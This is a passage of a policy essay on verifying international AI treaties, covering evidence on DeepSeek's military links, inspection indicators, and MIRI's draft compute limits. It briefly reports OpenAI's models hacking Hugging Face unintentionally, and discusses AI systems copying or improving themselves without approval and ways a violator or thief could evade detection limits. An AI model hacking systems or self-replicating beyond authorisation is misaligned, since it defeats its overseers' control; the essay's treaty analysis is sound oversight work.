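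There is now good evidence that the Chinese military wants DeepSeek's models. The tenders in the November 2026 congressional report name them, and one of those tenders, according to IANS, was for help with medical records. Showing that the company takes part is much harder. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an army can download and run them without contacting anyone. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in the same way, and told the congressional investigators that it had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one.

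The 150 mentions are therefore weak evidence of cooperation. Military buyers would name DeepSeek if the company were helping them, but they would also name it if it had simply published a capable free model, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1. The mentions are also far from independent, because they all refer to one popular product. Technology services would be much stronger evidence, because DeepSeek would have had to provide them itself. The official said that DeepSeek's support went beyond open access to its models, but the interview contained no contract or other document that an outsider could check.

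The congressional committees had more direct evidence about another company, Zhipu. They reported that people associated with a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. Unlike downloads, visits require contact with the company. But the committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, and they did not report what anyone discussed.

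The use of shell companies would suggest that DeepSeek wanted to evade export law, but a chatbot company that cannot legally buy the best chips has the same motive as a weapons laboratory. The official would not say whether the attempt had succeeded. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar*, the committee's chairman says that Nvidia's technical support helped DeepSeek reach leading capabilities, and that Chinese military systems now use its models. Nvidia's stated aim was to encourage AI development and improve its own products. Both accounts could be true, since a supplier can help a commercial customer whose product an army later adopts.

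The US government's actions on DeepSeek are also an unreliable guide to the strength of the evidence. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) reports that Republican lawmakers had urged the Pentagon to list DeepSeek as a Chinese military company. Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for a trade blacklist in 2025, but the administration held back the listing to avoid raising tensions with China. Officials may therefore leave a company unlisted even when they think the evidence is sufficient.

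Governments may also restrict a company for reasons unrelated to military work. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that an order made public in October bars American civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products, partly because the Chinese authorities might gain access to sensitive data. That risk would be a reason to avoid DeepSeek's servers even if the company had never worked for an army. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that China opposed "overstretching" the concept of national security, which disputes the American motive but does not address the claims about military support. DeepSeek again did not immediately comment.

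The public evidence does not prove that DeepSeek actively helped the military. The American government may know more, and the congressional report has a classified annex. Treaty inspectors could try to settle the question by examining DeepSeek's contracts, payment records and staff travel, or by checking whether the military had a version of the model that the public did not. If they proved that the company helped, they would still need to establish what the help was for, because a treaty that banned weapons work would probably allow a company to help army doctors with medical records.

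### What should follow suspicion

A 9% chance of guilt is enough to justify asking questions but far too low to justify punishment. When another party's information raises doubts about a state's declarations, the IAEA always approaches that state first, and it says it can resolve the concern in most cases. Some of the tips it has received proved accurate, and others were not credible.

In the example with 200 facilities, inspectors could write to all 35 they had flagged and ask for contracts, staff lists and evidence of customers. They should require each operator to preserve its records from that moment. Suppose they accept the answers from 90% of the permitted facilities and, because some violators lie convincingly, from 25% of the prohibited ones. About 3.1 permitted and 2.4 prohibited facilities would remain under suspicion, so the chance that a suspected facility is prohibited would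 rise from 9% to 43%.

Those few facilities would justify a closer look. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with more interviews and larger random samples of a site's chips and work. Inspectors could then set automated checks to release more than a pass or fail result, and read the code themselves only if doubts remained. Interviews are safer for employees if employers routinely send many of them to an office that the inspectors control, because the employer then can't tell who reported something.

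All this has to happen quickly because, as Daley points out, detecting a prohibited training run after the developer has finished and copied the model provides information but no warning. A treaty could set deadlines of a few days for answers and access, with permanent instruments recording what happens in the meantime.

The burden of proof should depend on what is at stake. Inspectors should have to give a reason for their questions, but they should not have to prove a violation first. The state should then have to produce the records the treaty requires it to keep, without having to prove that no secret programme exists anywhere, which even an honest government cannot do. Other governments should have to show that a violation is much more likely than not before they impose sanctions.

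A state might refuse to answer. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could then presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the treaty could make refusal itself a violation. The second option is usually fairer, because a state may refuse to protect an unrelated secret. It can then face a penalty for blocking the inspection without anyone having to claim they know what the inspection would have found.

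Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a state can't build up a serious violation from many doubtful ones. This would deter some cheating, but at a 43% chance of guilt, more than half the penalties would fall on innocent facilities. Extra inspections are a better response at that stage, since they burden an innocent operator less and may show that it did nothing wrong.

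### Whether to publish the indicators

Publishing a list of indicators would tell violators what to avoid. If they hid an indicator well enough that it appeared at only 20% of prohibited facilities, while it still appeared at 16% of permitted ones, its likelihood ratio would fall from 5 to 1.25. Only 2.5% of flagged facilities would then be guilty, hardly more than the 2% rate among all 200 facilities.

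This problem is worse when the indicators are easy to hide or fake. A weapons laboratory can easily take its guards out of uniform or keep publishing harmless papers. Faking a business large enough to explain thousands of chips is harder and involves more people who might talk. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through their supply chain to hunting for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. A violator who knows about the tracking still has to obtain chips. Tracking is little help against fine-tuning, which needs so few chips that almost every indicator is easy to avoid.

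If the whole list were secret, an accused state could not tell whether inspectors were applying the same standards to everyone, and an honest company would not know which records might clear it. Daley proposes testing ways to evade detection without publishing an "evasion manual". A panel that both sides trust would examine the sensitive methods and release only its conclusions and how uncertain they are.

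The IAEA tells states which six factors it considers and consults them about inspections, but sets out its detailed plan for each state in an internal document. AI inspectors could likewise publish the seven indicators while keeping secret how they weigh each one and which sites they will check next.

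## AI activities that could be prohibited on their face

A treaty can prohibit some activities on their face, meaning that observing the activity is enough to establish a violation. Inspectors then don't have to determine what a facility is for, which may remain unclear even after they weigh the indicators carefully.

A ban on the face of an activity applies whatever the intent, so the activity should have no permitted use worth protecting. An outsider must also be able to recognise it without knowing anyone's purpose. Filling artillery shells with sarin meets both conditions. Storing chlorine is easy to recognise, but waterworks need it. Designing a poison to kill people has no use worth protecting, but an outsider who saw the calculations might mistake them for drug research.

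### Wrong by nature and wrong by agreement

Releasing nerve agent in a town would be wrong even if no treaty mentioned it. Other acts are violations only because states have agreed to prohibit them. Like driving on the left, owning 5,000 AI chips without telling a foreign government is not inherently wrong. But once a treaty requires a declaration, leaving the chips undeclared is a violation, even if they are used only to forecast the weather.

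A duty to declare chips burdens honest owners fairly little. They lose some secrecy and have to fill in forms, but they can keep using the chips once they have reported them. A cap on training is a heavier burden, because a company can't carry out a run above the cap even if it reports the run openly.

### The red lines of 2024 and 2025

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed five red lines for AI. Under their proposal, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. Nor should any system seek undue power, give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, or consistently mislead its makers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

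In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines for AI by the end of 2026. They offered examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, but left the choice of red lines to governments. Tens of thousands of people signed a shorter statement, released a month later, demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

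The Beijing list names harms, but an inspector would struggle to check for some of them. For example, people can disagree about whether power is "undue". The red line on cyberattacks is more concrete, and AI systems may already have crossed it. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The company had not intended this, but lack of intent would not be a defence under a rule that ignores purpose.

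### Nuclear launch decisions

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Presidents Trump and Xi reached a wider understanding, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in a television interview. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major operation should start unless a human is involved. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons.

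A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would not hinder commerce or science, and history supports it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the report was wrong. An automatic system might have passed the alarm on or acted on it.

The best counterargument is deterrence. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want its retaliation to be certain, and automation is one way to promise that. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation, although most accounts say a few officers still had to act before anything was launched. Deterrence is at least as strong an argument for reliable communications and surviving commanders as for automation, and few governments would admit to wanting automated retaliation.

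The main difficulty with a promise to keep a person involved in nuclear launch decisions is recognizing a violation. It would lie in software and procedures deep inside a nuclear command system, which no state will open to a rival. The person could also be "involved" in name only, since an officer with four minutes to confirm a program's launch recommendation may simply agree. The promise is still useful because leaders have their own reasons for not handing this decision to a machine, but the other side would have to take it on trust.

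### Weapons that choose people as targets

Negotiators have spent far longer on autonomous weapons, in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) from the treaty's group of government experts provisionally defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still meets this definition if a person set the description of the target in advance.

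The experts proposed banning only some types and uses of the weapons that fit this definition. Their draft forbids using such weapons against civilians, or where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects as the law of war requires. It also forbids types that nobody could ever use lawfully. A drone that is legal over an empty desert could be illegal over a town, and an inspector who found it in a warehouse would learn very little about which use was planned. The draft also has a purpose-based exemption, which would let states keep some unlawful weapons, in the smallest necessary quantity, for training and for developing countermeasures.

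The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a simpler rule: a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously risk unlawful killings, including of soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects police forces, criminals and terrorists to acquire them.

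For other targets, it would limit autonomous weapons to things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The use of other objects can change quickly. For example, a bus can carry troops in the morning and civilians by the afternoon.

This narrower ban would allow many of the uses that armed forces defend most readily, such as shooting down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. Armies would still object that a drone has to act alone when an enemy jams its radio link. Being able to operate despite jamming is a real military advantage and the main reason a ban would be difficult to get, but it is a weaker reason to let the drone attack people as well as vehicles.

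An inspector can take a mine apart and find the trigger. A drone's equivalent is in its software, much of which may serve a legitimate purpose, because a program that recognises people can also stop the drone from firing when they are near. Switching from human approval to automatic attack may require changing only one setting. After a strike, the wreckage and video would show who died, but probably not whether a person chose the target.

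In August 2026 the ICRC and the United Nations warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line". Al-Monitor (2026) reported that autonomous weapons were already on the battlefield but that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no such attacks have happened if observers usually can't tell whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

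Even the definition of an autonomous weapon is unstable. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, the experts removed the word "identify" in May 2025, restored it in December and never settled what selecting a target means. Sari (2026) compares the group's wording with a definition that covers any weapon able to "select" and "engage" targets without human intervention. If a weapon must also identify targets on its own to count, a state could avoid the definition by having a person identify a group of possible targets and leaving the rest to the machine. According to a United Nations transcript of the talks, Israel welcomed the addition of the words "with lethal force", which could narrow the definition further.

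The treaty's members, who decide by consensus, met in Geneva in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that states agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an instrument, after some refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference president said the next stage should be used to work out which weapons the law of war already forbids and which it only regulates. Any result will come well after the deadline the public figures proposed in 2025.

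### Sexual images of real people

Among these candidates, only the European Union's ban on AI systems that make such images, or child abuse material, carries large fines. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower), according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

Child abuse material has almost no legitimate use to protect, and the law allows only the defences that already exist in national law. A sexual image of an adult can be legal or illegal depending on whether that person agreed to it. The law requires consent that is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and the image itself doesn't show whether such consent was given.

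Regulators can avoid this problem by testing the system. An official could upload a photograph of a consenting colleague and see whether the app produces a nude picture without asking for proof of consent. If it repeatedly does, the official has good evidence that such images are foreseeable, whatever the company says it intended. The official still has to judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Paul, Weiss notes that the European Commission and three British and Irish regulators have opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexual images, such as those made with the chatbot Grok, so companies will probably contest that judgement soon.

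The ban is an ordinary purpose rule when applied to users, and someone who makes such images on a private computer with a downloaded model is very hard to catch.

An arms treaty could also rely on testing what a system produces, but weapon designs are harder to assess than images. An examiner can see whether an image is sexual, but if a model is asked for a more contagious virus and returns a genetic sequence, finding out whether it works could require making the virus.

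### Models for pathogens and malicious code

A ban on AI models that design pathogens would also stop models used in gene therapy and vaccine development. Gene therapy researchers deliberately redesign viruses to enter human cells more efficiently, and vaccine developers want to predict which mutations will help a virus escape immunity. A weapons programme could use the knowledge in both kinds of model. Limiting the ban to design for hostile ends would again require regulators to judge the purpose of the work.

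Negotiators could try a narrower description, such as training a model to make a human virus both deadlier and more contagious. Few researchers need to do that, and those who do could work at registered sites, much as only two laboratories may hold smallpox. Doing it anywhere else would then violate the agreement. An inspector who read the training code and data might well recognise the violation, but finding the right computer is much harder because specialised models can be small and cheap to train.

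Malicious code is a worse candidate for being prohibited on its face, because security companies write it too. The part most suitable for such a ban is attacking a network without its owner's permission. The victim can at least report the intrusion, though not always identify the attacker, and most countries already treat it as a crime.

### Systems that copy or improve themselves

The worry is that an AI system could spread to computers its makers don't control, or improve its own capabilities faster than anyone can check. It is hard to think of a legitimate business that needs an AI system to do either.

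Ordinary versions of both activities are common, however. When more customers log on to a chatbot in the evening, software automatically copies the model to more servers. AI companies also use models to write code, including code for training the next model. Under the Beijing red line and in everyday practice, human approval separates these uses from prohibited ones, but approval can mean anything from a signature on each change to a general instruction given months earlier.

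Unauthorised copying is easier to recognise than unauthorised self-improvement. If a company's model weights turn up on servers that nobody at the company rented, something has gone wrong, whether a thief or the model moved them. For self-improvement, a treaty could require a named person to approve each training run and keep a signed record. Inspectors could then check for missing records, which would be violations, although a complete record would not prove that the person had read anything before signing.

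### Superintelligence

Superintelligence is the candidate with the largest claimed danger and benefit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI argues that a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. It concedes that its plan would sacrifice useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at every task. Whether superintelligence has uses worth protecting therefore depends on a probability that experts disagree about and inspectors cannot determine.

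Artificial superintelligence is also hard to recognize. MIRI's draft defines it as AI so far beyond people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This describes the fear accurately, but nobody could safely test a finished system against it, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

### Why the clearest wrongs leave so little trace

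Several of these acts are wrong because a human decision or consent is missing. Nobody decided to launch the missile, nobody chose the human target, the woman in the picture never consented, or no engineer approved the copy. Outsiders can photograph a missile or a server, but the photograph won't show whether anyone made the decision or gave consent. To check that, they need records, which the suspect usually holds.

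The violations that outsiders can see most easily are seldom wrong in themselves. A large building with 30 megawatts of power and no entry in the treaty's register is visible from space, but it may only be serving advertisements. MIRI proposes forbidding such visible activities to prevent the ones that are wrong in themselves.

### MIRI's four limits

Under MIRI's draft treaty, AI development that lacks the treaty body's authorisation and breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". American chip factories have to make a similar assumption about certain orders, but they can overturn it with evidence, which MIRI's clause does not allow. A company that trained an oversized model to find antibiotics would be in the same legal position as one trying to build a superintelligence, and inspectors would only have to measure the training run.

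| Limit | What the draft requires above it | What reaching it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP in a training run | Advance approval and monitoring | 16 H100 chips for about a week |
| 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | No such run | 16 H100s for about ten weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP in a training run | No such run | 16 H100s for about two years |
| Computing power or memory of 16 H100s | A declared site with monitoring | About $500,000 of chips at 2025 prices |

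The limits fit together. MIRI assumes that an H100 running at low numerical precision does about 10^15 useful operations a second, so 16 of them can do

16 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP a day.

At that rate, the largest permitted unmonitored cluster would reach the monitoring limit in 7.3 days but would take two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit. Cheating on a useful scale therefore requires more chips, and having them together outside a monitored site is already a violation. In the data centre with four tenants, 20,000 chips running at the slower rate of 4 × 10^14 operations a second could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours, so the draft puts large sites under continuous monitoring.

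The separate limit for older models exists because by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many. A treaty can't recall those weights, but MIRI thinks it can stop people from improving the models much. The million-dollar fine-tuning run described earlier would use about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly five times the limit for older models.

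Several details are meant to stop evasion. Developers must count operations in whichever of two ways gives the higher total, so they can't get under a limit by changing the format of their numbers. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if they work on a task together. The memory limit also affects anyone who steals a large model. Running a 2-trillion-weight model at full precision takes four servers with about 4,500 gigabytes of memory in total, which exceeds the limit of 1,280. But if the thief compressed each weight to half a byte, the 1,000-gigabyte model would just fit on a single server with eight H200s, which is below both the memory limit and the computing limit.

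States would have 120 days to register their clusters and move them to declared sites, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until the treaty body certified its destruction. Such a rule might have helped Iraq avoid trouble over the weapons it destroyed in secret. States would also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers. MIRI compares this to the 1991 START treaty, which barred long-range missiles from space-launch sites, separating two kinds of rocket that inspectors had struggled to distinguish.

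### The lawful work that the limits would stop

Leading AI developers could not train new models of the size they already sell. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24, so training either would have been illegal. People could keep using existing models, so the chatbot firm in the shared data centre would stay in business, but its product would become outdated.

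The monitoring limit would affect smaller developers. If the weather service trained a forecasting model for 30 days on 32 chips, each running at 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run would use 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The service would have to hand over its code and give the treaty body supervised access to all its data. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to visit the site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. A national weather service might tolerate this, but a drug company with an American or Chinese competitor would have good reason to worry, even though the draft forbids inspectors to take data away.

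The defence ministry's fine-tuning run of 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the monitoring limit and needs no approval. The articles set limits for each run but do not specify whether successive runs on one model count together, so the ministry could perhaps repeat the run many times.

The draft's limits are badly placed for preventing chemical weapons or cyberattacks, because they stop a lot of harmless work and permit much dangerous work. They make more sense for preventing superintelligence, assuming that building it requires a huge training run and that building it by accident would be as bad as building it deliberately. MIRI would rather limit what models can do. It limits computation instead because developers can measure it in advance, and it sets the limits low because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous.

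It also cites earlier treaties with numerical caps. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the 1922 naval treaty required its members to scrap ships they had already built. These treaties show that states will accept a somewhat arbitrary limit, even one below what they already have. They are less useful for judging how much a cap would burden civilians, because hospitals and shops did not depend on battleships.

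### When training methods improve

Like any fixed threshold, these limits would weaken as training became more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds a year, the rate that MIRI cites, then after four years a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take

10^24 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP,

and 16 chips could train it in nine days instead of two years. A single discovery can also do the work of several years at once. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

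The draft restricts the research behind such improvements and lets the head of the treaty body lower a limit immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. Still, MIRI says that consumer computers would become dangerous if progress continued long enough, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if possible.

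No training limit would stop all progress, because the draft does not count the extra computation that newer models use to answer questions. MIRI acknowledges that if someone has already trained a model that is dangerous to run, a treaty must also control its use, which requires more intrusive checks. It also admits that a method of building AI with few chips would defeat the approach. A limit on computation can therefore delay progress, but the length of the delay depends on whether the research restrictions work, and those are the hardest part of the draft to enforce.

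### Definitions at the edges

A critic could say that MIRI's numbers only shift the vagueness to the terms they depend on. MIRI acknowledges that its definition of AI may be broad enough to include a spellchecker. It found no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and a "training run" includes almost any process that adjusts a model's weights.

Numerical thresholds remove much of this problem. A spellchecker may count as AI, but nobody trains one with 10^22 FLOP. If two governments disagree about whether a processor is an AI chip, they can measure how fast it calculates, whereas the experts in Geneva spent two years discussing the word "identify". Choosing 16 chips rather than 15 or 17 is arbitrary in the same way as a speed limit, but drivers and police can still agree on what the speed limit is.

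Even a precise limit on chips helps only if inspectors can find violations. MIRI thinks clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, is unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expects those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. An inspector who counted 40 chips in an office would know at once that the owner had broken the rule, but it would be hard to know which office to visit.

The exceptions would also require judgments about purpose. The treaty body could allow larger training runs for activities it considers safe, such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations. Someone would have to decide whether a proposed medical model was really medical, as inspectors must under a purpose rule. But the company would have to ask before it starts training, and officials could refuse if they were in doubt.
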